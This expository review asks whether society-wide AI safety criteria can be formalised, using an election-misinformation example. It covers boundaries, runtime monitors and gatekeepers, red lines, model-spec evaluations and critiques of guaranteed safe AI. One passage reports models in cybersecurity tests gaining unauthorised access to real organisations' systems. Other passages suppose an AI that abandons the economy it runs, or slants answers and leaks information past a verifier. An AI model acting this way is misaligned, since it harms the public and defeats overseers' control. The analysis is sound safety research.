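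Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple thinks a boundary criterion could protect people from violence and pandemics, but probably not from cancer. A bullet or a virus comes from outside a person's Markov blanket, whereas a tumour grows inside it, so an AI system would have to cross that boundary to stop the tumour.

Nora Ammann, who worked with Dalrymple on his research programme, sketches a check for the pandemic case in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. To show that a virus cannot infect humans, it is enough to show that no pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells lets the virus in. This does not require simulating a whole body. The check is a sound over-approximation, and it would also forbid some useful gene therapies.

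Boundaries work much less well in the election example. A voter who reads the wrong polling date on a screen takes in the error through the eyes, which are part of P, where the definition permits outside influence. Infiltration is therefore zero however many voters the service misleads. Dalrymple wants boundaries to yield rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. A ban on deception would presumably fall under autonomy, but it would need a further rule about which inputs are acceptable, and that rule would have to mention truth or belief.

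Boundaries around groups are less definite than those around bodies. A commenter on the 2024 dialogue noted that the limits of property and of municipalities depend on law and custom, and vary wildly. Bodies have unclear cases too, such as how much alcohol one person may serve another before it counts as a violation. Critch's variables describe the world in complete detail, so nobody could compute infiltration as he defines it. A verifier would need a compressed version of those variables, and the blanket would have to follow people as they move.

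### Whether a finite list can be enough

Critics doubt that any finite list of duties could secure existential safety. They give the example of an AI system that runs the entire economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining it. Everyone dies, even though the system never intruded on anyone's body or home.

A defender of boundaries replied that an AI system which promises support and then withdraws it has taken something from the people who planned around the promise. That works if there was a promise, but people can come to depend on a system that never made one. A better reply is to add items to the list. In the 2024 dialogue, Dalrymple agreed that boundaries would not cover all of safety and that the list would also need items such as clean water and clean air. Elsewhere he has suggested guaranteeing everyone enough resources for at least their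 previous standard of living. With that guarantee on the list, the AI system could not simply withdraw its support. But an item can be added only after someone has thought of the case it covers, and the critics worry about cases nobody has thought of.

Dalrymple also argues that the list only has to work for a while. Kolly and Segerie describe him as optimistic about finding requirements that would ensure safety for a few weeks, until something better is available, and they warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. The short time limit makes the hypothesis easier to believe but less useful for society-wide requirements. Critch said that many ways to ruin a society take years. People losing control of their institutions is one of them, and a list designed for a few weeks could miss it.

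Prohibitions also conflict with each other. Killing Hitler in 1940 would have violated one boundary and might have prevented millions of violations. An AI system that minimised the total number of violations could allow the killing, but it would be trading some people off against others, which the prohibitions were meant to avoid. Dalrymple once suggested scoring the world by how its worst-off citizen fares. Under that rule, once one person has suffered a grave violation, lesser violations against everyone else no longer change the score.

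D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, makes a more general case against relying on duties. He argues that moral behaviour can differ from safe behaviour, and that an advanced AI system governed by a standard duty-based morality need not be especially safe. Where morality and safety conflict, he would choose safety. Dalrymple's proposal is less exposed to this argument than its name suggests, because its features score what happens in the world. An AI system that let everyone die could still obey a duty not to kill, but it would fail a requirement to maintain a score that falls when people die in large numbers.

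### Staying where recovery is possible

Engineers already write prohibitions of this general kind for robots. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) defines a reach-avoid specification as a set of initial, target and unsafe states, together with a minimum probability ρ of reaching the target without entering an unsafe state on the way. In the paper's example, a robot in a warehouse with slippery floors must get from one room to the next without hitting a wall, with a probability of at least 0.88.

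The proof is a certificate, a function C that gives every state a number. C must be at most 1 in the initial states and at least 1/(1 − ρ), here 1/0.12 or about 8.3, in the unsafe ones. In between, C must fall on average at every step until the robot reaches the target. A quantity that starts at 1 and never rises on average has at most a 12% chance of ever reaching 8.3. The robot therefore has at least an 88% chance of avoiding the walls, and the fall in C brings it to the target.

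The certificate can still provide a guarantee when part of the environment changes. If the robot's behaviour becomes unpredictable in one region, and c is the lowest value of C in that region, the guarantee becomes the smaller of ρ and 1 − 1/c. If c is below 1, there is no guarantee. When an obstacle appeared in another room of the warehouse, Lutz and colleagues could still guarantee 0.70 without retraining.

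So far, certificates of this kind work only for small models. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) obtained full guarantees for systems whose state can be described by up to five numbers, or dimensions. By sampling states they reached at least ten dimensions, but that guarantee holds only with high confidence and leaves out a small part of the state space. An election model that tracked the share of mistaken voters in each of twelve language groups would need twelve numbers, and more if it included how rumours travel.

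Another approach avoids proving anything about the most complicated part of the system. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the simplex design, which combines a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a backup controller, and a monitor that switches to the backup when a violation is imminent. The backup in Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, is a very simple fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

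The original design required engineers to prove that the backup was safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removed that requirement. Its monitor always holds a plan already checked to keep the system safe indefinitely, such as pulling over to the side of the road and stopping. It lets the advanced controller's next command through only if it can verify that a new plan beginning with that command is also safe indefinitely. If the check fails or takes too long, the monitor carries out the old plan. Because the system starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, it stays safe even if both controllers are faulty. In one case, neural networks with direct control of a group of F-16s caused a collision. With the monitor in place, 15 aircraft crossed the same circle at least 1,500 feet apart.

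Ammann recommends this design to people who doubt that anyone can define safety. The advanced controller only has to stay in states from which the backup can recover, rather than satisfy a complete definition of safety. The verifier needs to check just a few steps ahead.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a stationary lorry 30 metres away, and it must never come within 2 metres of the lorry. The backup plan is to brake at 5 metres per second squared, which takes 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres, so at this speed the car can recover from 12 metres away or more. The advanced controller's first command is to hold speed for one second. That would leave 20 metres, so the monitor allows it. A second later the controller issues the same command, which would leave 10 metres. The monitor blocks it and brakes, and the car stops 10 metres from the lorry. If the road may be wet, and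 the brakes may deliver anything from 2.5 to 5 metres per second squared, the proof has to cover the worst case. Braking could then take 20 metres and recovery would require 22, so the monitor would block the first command as well.

The obvious backup for the election service is to switch it off, but a rumour can keep spreading after the switch-off, whereas a stopped car stays where it is. Suppose that m can grow by 20% a week for three weeks after the switch-off, until official corrections take effect. It could reach 1.2³, or about 1.73, times its starting value, so recovery is possible only while m is below 0.10/1.73, or about 5.8%. If another week of service could add one percentage point, the monitor must block that week once m reaches 4.8%. If the survey that measures m may be two points too low, the monitor must block it once the reading reaches 2.8%. All these thresholds depend on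 the made-up growth rate of 20%. With the simplex design, engineers don't have to model the AI service in detail, but they still need an accurate model of the electorate.

### Red lines

Campaigners and policymakers have their own lists of prohibitions, usually called red lines. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, connects them with formal verification. In a talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he argued that AI systems must be provably beneficial, with formal mathematical guarantees. He is also one of nine contributors to the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), which calls formal proof the gold standard for establishing properties of software. It says a red line should prohibit behaviour that is well defined, measurable and obviously unacceptable, and should apply across contexts, places and times. Complying should also take much more engineering than a simple filter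 on outputs.

Russell and the other contributors list nine candidate prohibitions and admit that some are unclear. Whether advice on weapons of mass destruction is effective depends on what the user intends and already knows. Defamation law has grey areas and differs between countries. Countries also differ in which categories their discrimination laws protect.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is a campaign with more than 300 prominent signatories. Its launch announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), urged governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. The campaign gives examples but does not endorse any specific red line, and it leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. The table applies the test of clarity to examples from both lists.

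| Red line | What a checker would need | Precise enough to check? |
|---|---|---|
| No AI control of nuclear launches | A rule that every launch order carries a human authorisation | Yes |
| No breaking into computer systems | A record of which systems the AI may enter | Yes, where such a record exists |
| No self-replication | A list of permitted machines and a definition of a copy | Mostly; a smaller model trained to imitate the original is a borderline case |
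| Immediate shutdown if humans lose control | A stop signal, a time limit and a test for loss of control | The stopping is, the loss of control is not |
| No posing as a human | A notice in every conversation | The notice is, the user's belief is not |
| No discrimination | A list of protected groups and a measure of unequal treatment | Only once a jurisdiction has chosen both |
| No help with weapons of mass destruction | The user's intentions and prior knowledge | No |
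| No defamation | The truth about a person and the local law | No |
| No superhuman persuasion of large populations | A scale of persuasive ability and a test for manipulation | No |

The precise red lines concern events inside computer systems, such as an order without an authorisation or a login without permission. They could prevent disasters that affect a whole society, but checking them doesn't require measuring the state of that society. The red line on persuasion concerns the public and explicitly covers influence operations aimed at elections. It applies to systems that persuade better than human experts and are used to "manipulate large populations simultaneously". An auditor would need agreed definitions of these terms. The election formula is more exact because it replaces them with a share of voters and a deadline, but an auditor would still need a way to measure m.

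### ARIA changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on approaches like Dalrymple's since 2024, through a programme called Safeguarded AI that he directed at first. The original plan was to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

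In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained why the programme stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI that could use its verification tools. Frontier models had kept exceeding his expectations, and he now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive without ARIA's money. He thought it more likely than not that he would select no team. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the selection immediately, and ARIA did so shortly before applications closed.

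Ammann, who was the programme's director by May 2026, reports in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning machine learning models to building an open-source toolkit for formal modelling and proof. According to the thesis, ARIA changed direction because AI had progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. It turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. In the November interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which used to communicate over dedicated wires and now use the internet. He had a precedent in HACMS, a US defence research programme whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people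 on board.

The change of course is not evidence that society-wide requirements are impossible to write, because neither reason for it was a failed attempt to write one. It does mean that the programme's first results will be about firewalls and similar systems, and verifying a firewall would not make m any easier to measure. The loss of hope for gatekeepers also matters, because a criterion protects the public only if somebody makes developers meet it.

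The thesis retains some broader aims, including funding for research on combining people's preferences and on auditing specifications. It gives an example of a specification that limits the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, the baseline that Richens and colleagues used. Another aim is to formalise models of epidemics and whole economies. The thesis suggests that work on such models may have to check consistency rather than prove correctness. Checking consistency would be too weak to support a limit on m.

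In her reply to critics, Ammann had already said that she expects guarantees to work in fields with solid science and no dominant chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She considers chatbots a poor fit because natural language is too open-ended. She is also doubtful about problems that depend on individual people's actions, unless something like the law of large numbers smooths those actions out. In an electorate, that smoothing depends on voters making mistakes independently. If each of a million voters had an independent 5% chance of being misled, the share misled, m, would almost never differ from 5% by more than a tenth of a percentage point. But voters who hear the same rumour make the same mistake together, and then a large electorate does not keep m that stable.

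## The view that the criterion should be learned or interpreted, not written as a formula

Anyone who writes a formal definition or a list of prohibitions has to decide in advance what counts as a violation. Some researchers would leave part of that decision open and have an AI system learn the criterion from people or interpret a text people have written.

The main argument for learning or interpreting the criterion is that people recognise harm more reliably than they define it. Suppose the election service tells a voter that most polling stations close at eight, without saying that hers closes at six. An election official would call that misleading, but the statement is true and would pass a rule requiring every stated time to match the official register. A written rule also covers only the cases its author thought of, whereas a system that treats its criterion as uncertain has a reason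 to stop and ask.

The argument is weaker for a whole society than for a single answer. An official can judge one answer by reading it. For a society, people could teach a system which voters count as misled, but someone would still have to measure m, the share of mistaken voters.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formalizes the idea of asking as a game, now usually called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in a shared environment and receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, both players' actions and a parameter θ. Only the human can observe θ, which represents what the human wants. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the possible values of θ, and the human knows this distribution. Because the reward is shared, the human benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, although the rules of the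 game require neither.

Suppose a false polling date is circulating, and the election service could send every user an unprompted correction. Sending it has a value of 10 if the electoral office welcomes such messages and −10 if the office regards them as interference. Doing nothing has a value of 0, and asking the office subtracts 1. The service estimates a 0.6 probability that the office welcomes such messages.

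Send without asking: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Ask, and send only if the office agrees: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = 5

Asking is better because a refusal saves the service from a loss of 10. The advantage shrinks as the service becomes more confident, and once the probability of a welcome passes 0.9, the loss from asking exceeds the expected loss it prevents. A system that starts out certain never asks, even if it is wrong. The advantage also disappears if the official gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, because asking is then worth 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2, which is no better than sending the message unasked.

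Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a verifier could check properties within such a game, most naturally that the AI system is provably beneficial to the human. In the example, a verifier could confirm that asking first leaves the office better off than doing nothing by 5 on average, but not that the office always gains, because an office that objects loses 1 by being asked and gets nothing in return. It would be easier to check a narrower property that concerns only the service's own calculations, namely that the service never sends an unprompted correction without asking when it puts the chance of an objection above 0.1.

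Any proof of benefit also needs an assumption about how the official's answers relate to what the office wants, because people's preferences can't be determined from their behaviour alone. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points to a related difficulty in solving these games. What the robot should conclude from an action depends on the human's entire policy, including what the human would have done with a different goal. If the official replies "fine" to every question, the reply carries no information. The basic game also has only one human. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) noted in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that when there are many people with different interests, some may gain by misleading the robot about what they want.

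### Several specifications at once

A verifier does not have to wait until people have agreed on one specification. The definition of guaranteed safe AI also allows a probability distribution over several. Take the voter who has the right date but the wrong closing time. Suppose officials give a probability of 0.9 to a narrow definition of m that leaves such voters out, and 0.1 to a broad one that includes them. In the world model, the chance that m reaches 10% is 0.0004 on the narrow definition and 0.004 on the broad one. The weighted average is

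0.9 × 0.0004 + 0.1 × 0.004 = 0.00076

which is under the limit of 0.001. But if the broad definition is the right one, the service runs four times the permitted risk.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose using the most cautious plausible estimate of harm instead of the average. They imagine a committee on which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote can go wrong if that member is in the minority. The committee's highest estimate of harm can't be too low, because it is at least as high as the correct member's. To keep far-fetched theories from blocking every action, they exclude those that the data have made too improbable.

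Each theory τ assigns probabilities to the observations and to harm, written H = 1. After seeing data D, the system ranks the theories by their posterior probability, which is proportional to the prior probability times the probability that the theory gave to the data. A theory stays in the plausible set K if it has at least a fraction α of the combined posterior probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at all times and for every proposed action x:

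P(H = 1 | x, τ\*, D) ≤ the largest value of P(H = 1 | x, τ, D) for any τ in K

Here τ\* is the true theory. The result assumes that τ\* is one of the candidate theories and has a prior above zero, and that α is less than δ times that prior. The data don't have to be independent samples, which helps in an election, where each answer can change what later voters believe. A simpler version for independent samples holds only after some unknown amount of data.

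In the example, the broad definition stays in K unless α is above 0.1, so the bound is 0.004 and the launch fails. A realistic α would be far smaller. To support a tolerance of 0.001, δ must be below 0.001. If the true theory started with a prior of one in a hundred, α would have to be below 0.00001. A theory with a hundred-thousandth of the probability could then block the launch, and if there were many candidate theories, one of them probably would.

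The same trade-off appeared in a small experiment by Bengio and colleagues. An agent chose among ten slot-machine arms, with 1,024 possible settings of the payouts, and any payout above a threshold blew up the machine. The safeguard rejected almost every action when α was near 0, and explosions were frequent when α was near 1. Intermediate values performed roughly as well as averaging over the theories, so the cautious method had no clear practical advantage in this test, although averaging has no comparable guarantee.

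The cautious method does help when the data cannot distinguish between two readings of harm. For example, harm might mean that m has reached 10%, or that the survey reports 10%. As long as the survey works, both readings predict the same observations. A small α keeps both in K, so the safeguard would still block an action that lowered the survey figure while m rose.

Bengio and colleagues leave the design of the process that supplies data about harm to later work. For society-wide criteria this is a large omission, because observing voters won't reveal whether being told the wrong closing time counts as being misled. They also leave open how a machine could start from a description of harm in ordinary language and learn a distribution over its formal readings.

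### Constitutions and model specifications

AI companies already write their criteria in ordinary language and leave a model to interpret them, which is level 2 on the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues. OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, around five values on 29 October 2026. It explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 listed the values in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, respect for human autonomy, and care. It also reported that OpenAI admitted current models do not yet fully meet the new version.

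Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models, which it rewrote in January 2026 to explain the reasons behind its intentions. *Claude's Constitution* says it is the final authority on the company's vision for Claude, but that the model's behaviour may depart from that vision. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the text to generate training data and rank responses. The constitution also includes a few absolute bans, such as one on helping with bioweapons.

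Several groups have measured how consistently models apply such documents. In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues tested models against their own developer's document and used the same model as judge. Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. Some failures came from the documents' wording. OpenAI's document limited models to generic advice with a disclaimer in an emergency, so the judges marked models as non-compliant when they explained how to perform CPR.

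OpenAI's own figures are somewhat higher. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, used 596 simple, everyday requests without tricks and found compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model in the test. An AI grader scored the responses. It was more accurate when each prompt came with a short note, checked by a person, on what compliance meant in that case, although the Model Spec was in principle enough without the notes.

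AI judges also disagree with each other. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three models from different companies the whole Model Spec and asked whether particular responses complied. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the three together scored 0.42. The failure rate therefore depended heavily on how their verdicts were combined. On the requests that had most divided OpenAI's five models, all five failed in 9.7% of cases if a majority of judges had to object, and in 49.4% if one objection was enough.

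Better judges would presumably agree more often, but they could not remove contradictions in the text. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) extracted 405 rules from the August 2026 Model Spec and confirmed five pairs of equal rank that no response could satisfy together. In one pair, the first rule required the model to translate text for automated use without comment, and the second required it to point out false premises. If a developer asks for a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", the model must break one of them. A leaflet with the wrong polling date would create the same conflict, and translating it without comment could mislead voters who read the translation.

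Xie and colleagues kept the rules in English because, they argue, formal languages lose the differences between "may", "should" and "must", and between defaults and exceptions. They used a language model to check for contradictions. For each one, the model had to describe a concrete situation, show that two conflicting rules applied to it, and explain why nothing else in the document resolved the conflict. It reported 13 contradictions, and people confirmed five. When they gave the model the whole document and just asked for contradictions, it reported 16, none of which proved correct. So an AI interpreter can help to audit a criterion, but people still have to check its findings.

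A document in ordinary language is easy to change when it turns out to be wrong. OpenAI revised the Model Spec at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026. However, results about one version, including the five contradictions, may not apply to the next. A new version also may not settle hard cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not show what to do in difficult cases.

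All these tests score individual responses, so nobody can convert a compliance rate of 87% into a value of m. The other 13% might be harmless lapses of style, or they might include a wrong answer that the service gives to everybody who asks about polling day.

### Formulas with learned parts

A hybrid specification, level 4 on the scale, keeps the logical formula but uses a neural network for the predicates that are hardest to define. A predicate is a condition that is true or false of a given thing. For the election, officials could label several thousand interview records as "misled" or "not misled", and engineers could train a network to reproduce their labels. The share of voters the network labels as misled, m̂, then replaces m in the election formula.

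What a proof then covers depends on how the verifier treats the network. It can ignore how the network works and use only its output. This is enough to prove, for instance, that the service switches off within an hour whenever m̂ reaches 0.05:

G≤8 weeks ( m̂ ≥ 0.05 → F≤1 hour off )

The arrow means "if … then". The proof concerns only the switch, so it holds however badly the network labels voters. To prove that m̂ will stay below 0.10, the verifier also needs a world model that predicts the network's output as voters' beliefs change.

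Neither proof covers the gap between m̂ and m. Suppose tests show that the network misses 20% of misled voters and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Then

m̂ = 0.8m + 0.01(1 − m)

When m is 0.10, m̂ is only 0.089, so engineers would have to put 0.089 in the formula to enforce a limit of 0.10 on m. That correction is valid only while the network's error rates stay the same. If a new kind of rumour appears and the network misses half of the misled voters, m can reach about 0.16 before m̂ reaches 0.089.

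Still, people can test the hybrid's learned judgment separately. Auditors can compare the network's labels with those of officials, one voter at a time, while the deadline, the threshold and the permitted probability remain explicit. With a constitution, a model interprets all of these together.

The network can also have an "unsure" label, and the verifier can treat those cases as nondeterminism. If the network labels 6% of voters as misled and another 5% as unsure, the count of misled voters could be anything from 6% to 11%. A proof has to cover the highest figure, so the service fails. Officials could then examine the unsure cases. If they cleared two of the five percentage points, the maximum would fall to 9%, and the service would be under the limit.

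## The view that such criteria cannot usefully be formalised

The approaches described so far all assume that people could learn something useful about the world from a proof about a world model. Some critics doubt this. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that formal verification will not produce strong guarantees against the AI threats people worry about most. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likes formal verification but argued in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that its advocates promise too much. He maintains Hypothesis, a software testing library with about a million users.

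Both critics had in mind *Provably safe systems*, in which Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) called provable compliance with human requirements the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. Ammann's reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, defended the weaker claim that guaranteed safe AI deserves serious investment. Some of the disagreement comes from the difference between the two claims.

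### Proofs about symbols

Dickson's basic objection is that proofs concern symbols, whereas AI systems act on physical things and people. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not cause a failure. They proved nothing about the physical process of landing, or about what a defective transistor might do to the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would only reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

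Ammann accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but replies that the model only has to be sound, which is less demanding than being exact. For example, a model that specifies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees is sound if the temperature does stay below 50, even though the model cannot distinguish 20 degrees from 45. Likewise, a sound model of the election only has to give a ceiling that m, the share of mistaken voters, never exceeds, rather than predict m itself.

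In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds dismissed the idea that anyone could build sound models that are not vacuous, meaning too loose to rule anything out. The election example illustrates the difficulty. Suppose engineers prove that the service will give at most 1,000 of 50 million voters a wrong polling date. If each of them tells at most 200 others, who tell no one else, the error reaches at most 201,000 people, or 0.4% of the electorate. But one of the 1,000 might have a million followers, who might also pass it on. The only certain upper bound is the whole electorate, which is too loose to prove that m stays below 10%.

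Ammann's example of a good simplified model does not answer this objection. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the soft rubber hitting the ball, but approximating it with three extra springs worked well enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann notes that nobody has certified how far the springs can depart from real rubber. The example shows that a rough model can be useful, but does not show that the model is sound.

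Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that an AI system that could endanger humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably. If it can predict the world that well, they reason, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This overlooks that a system could mislead voters by picking a plan whose effects it can predict, whereas a verifier has to bound the effects of everything the system might do, including actions whose consequences nobody can predict.

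### Complexity and missing data

Dickson also argues that the gravest threats are too complex to model, because they involve AI systems interacting with people. Misinformation is one of his examples. The builder of a world model cannot know whether someone will post a chatbot's answer online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so it is unclear whose minds the model should include. Misinformation is also hard to define, since a genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people.

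Ammann, one of the approach's main defenders, concedes much of this. She thinks it suits neither chatbots nor most problems that depend on individual people's actions. The election service is a chatbot, and m depends on what individual voters believe and repeat, so she and the critics nearly agree about the full election formula. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, and to the dangers of advanced AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary, though he admits that these are often different advocates. His complaint is fair for society-wide criteria, because hardly any of the feasible examples require a model of the public.

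Ammann does suggest one way to restrain a manipulative AI system without modelling its audience. The system must prove that its answer is the only correct one. It can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. A polling date would pass this test, but a summary of the candidates' tax policies would not, because the system could slant it by choosing among countless accurate versions. A commenter pointed out that the system could still leak more than one bit, for instance by answering some questions faster than others.

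Dickson's third objection is that a model needs more data about the starting state of the world than anyone has. He cites a project in which scientists at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann replies that only a deterministic model needs complete data, because a proof about a nondeterministic model can cover a range of starting states.

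Suppose a survey shows that between 1% and 3% of voters are mistaken when the election service launches, and the model allows that share to rise by at most 5 percentage points in eight weeks. The worst case is 8%, and the service passes. If the survey had put the starting share between 1% and 7%, the worst case would be 12% and the service would fail. So Ammann is right that the data can be incomplete, but fewer useful systems will pass when the data is less complete.

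Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but not to help with models and specifications soon enough. The prediction about proofs has held up well. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that the success rate of automated verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. AI systems could also write code together with its proof in 82% of attempts in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

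The second half is harder to judge. Dickson argued that human-level AI would be like adding more experts to problems that experts had already worked on for decades. That argument looks weaker now that AI has answered mathematical questions that experts had failed to answer for decades. However, a model of an electorate also needs observations of voters, which better reasoning does not supply.

### Model error over many steps

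Dickson accuses advocates of promising a failure rate of zero, and says the most anyone can offer is an estimate. Ammann disagrees that these are the only options, because a verifier can prove a bound, such as a chance of at most 1% that a temperature exceeds 15 degrees. People also need to allow for the chance that the model used in the proof is wrong.

The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ from the first section does this in the simplest way. If ε, the chance that the model is wrong at each step, is one in a thousand, then over 1,000 steps the result is

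0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A model that is 99.9% reliable at each step therefore supports only 37% assurance over 1,000 steps, which is just under six weeks if each step lasts an hour. Keeping 99.9% assurance for that long would require a per-step failure probability, ε, of about one in a million.

Dickson predicted that any guarantees would cover only short periods. Ammann calls the length an open question, but thinks that short guarantees could achieve a lot, particularly in the simplex designs described earlier. The assurance is about 99% over ten steps, but it is 37% again over a hundred consecutive ten-step periods, or 1,000 steps. Short periods therefore help only if somebody catches the model's errors between periods. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions, and a rule that at the end of each period the system stops or enters a safe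 mode unless it passes verification again.

Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. But monitoring would still be useful then, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, and the monitor checks for signs that it isn't.

The formula treats model error as a small new risk at every step, but a model can also be wrong from the start. This happened in cybersecurity tests that Anthropic ran on its Claude models. The company told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environments had a live connection. In four incidents, models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. When Anthropic reported the first three in July 2026, it attributed the error to a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner. It did not identify the fourth, from January, until August.

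Nobody had offered a formal proof that these tests were safe. But even a valid proof that the models could not affect outside systems would have protected no one if its world model left out the internet connection. The false assumption that there was no connection was an ordinary one about how somebody had configured a computer, and it went unnoticed for months.

A defender of guaranteed safe AI could reply that this assumption was easy to write down and check. An alarm on any traffic to a public internet address would probably have exposed the error quickly. For the election service, a comparable assumption might be that no other chatbot copies its answers, but no simple alarm can detect such copying.

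### Whether a world model only moves the problem

Hatfield-Dodds has a more basic complaint about world models. He says of the three-part scheme of world model, specification and verifier that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people did threat modelling directly, listing what could go wrong and asking why each item would or would not be a problem.

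For the election service, the list might include an out-of-date register, a network that changes a date while rephrasing it, and a campaign that plants a false address on a web page the service reads. Each item suggests a remedy. Engineers can prove that some of the remedies work, including the small program that copies dates straight from the register. They don't need a theory of how rumours spread to do this. A small team with a few weeks before an election would do better to start with this list than with the formula for m.

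Moving the problem can still be worthwhile. A threat model also rests on assumptions, which may be unstated. In a written world model the assumptions are explicit, so a regulator can challenge them, and developers can reuse the model for the next system. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. There is no comparable theory of electorates.

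A list of threats also doesn't show how safe the system is once the remedies are in place. Engineers can estimate how often the system will fail with a fault tree, a diagram that combines the failure rates of the system's parts. If the register lookup and a human checker each miss one error in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same error one time in a million. If the checker relies on the same faulty register, both could miss it as often as one time in a thousand. People who want a failure rate from threat modelling therefore need a model of the world too.

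Hatfield-Dodds also argues that the weights of a large neural network are intractable to reason about. Ammann largely agrees, but says the guarantees are not meant to be about the weights. In a comment on her reply, Omohundro explained that the network could instead compute anything, as long as it submitted a proof with each proposed action and a simple gatekeeper blocked any action whose proof failed. He added that a complex system without a proof is very likely to be unsafe, because powerful AI systems will find and exploit its weaknesses. If he is right, society badly needs such proofs, but that need is not evidence that anyone can write the specification they would require.

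Dickson also objects that, even with a perfect proof, a customer can't easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. In response, Ammann proposes combining cryptographic authentication with tamper-resistant hardware, but still listed this as an open challenge in the Safeguarded AI programme thesis of May 2026.

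### The dispute about DNA synthesis

The two sides argued most about a proposal that machines that make DNA should come with a proof of safety. They had different properties in mind. The table lists these properties alongside rough counterparts for the election service.

| Property to prove | What the world model must describe | Election counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| The machine makes only sequences on an approved list | The machine and its controls | The service prints only dates from the official register |
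| The product cannot get into human cells | How pairs of proteins interact | No answer contradicts the register |
| The product is harmless to people | Human biology, over years | m stays below 10% |

Hatfield-Dodds took the proposal to mean that the machine must prove its product harmless, and said this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson thought such a proof would require simulating entire human bodies. Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had meant only the approved list, which a biosafety board might draw up. Ammann defended the check on entry into cells, described earlier.

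The ambitious version that the critics dispute appears in work by Dalrymple and colleagues, who imagine an AI system that verifies whether the risk of harmful uses of a given sequence stays below a conservative bound.

Each side is right about the property it is considering. The approved list is feasible because the board decides what is safe, so the verifier doesn't have to. A proof about the list would still be valuable, since it would guarantee that a rogue AI system could not order anything not on the list. But a limit on m is in the bottom row, where the critics' objections are strongest.

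### Young's theorem

Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds make practical objections, which better science might overcome. Young (2025) argues in *What is Harm?* that a complete specification of harm is impossible in principle.

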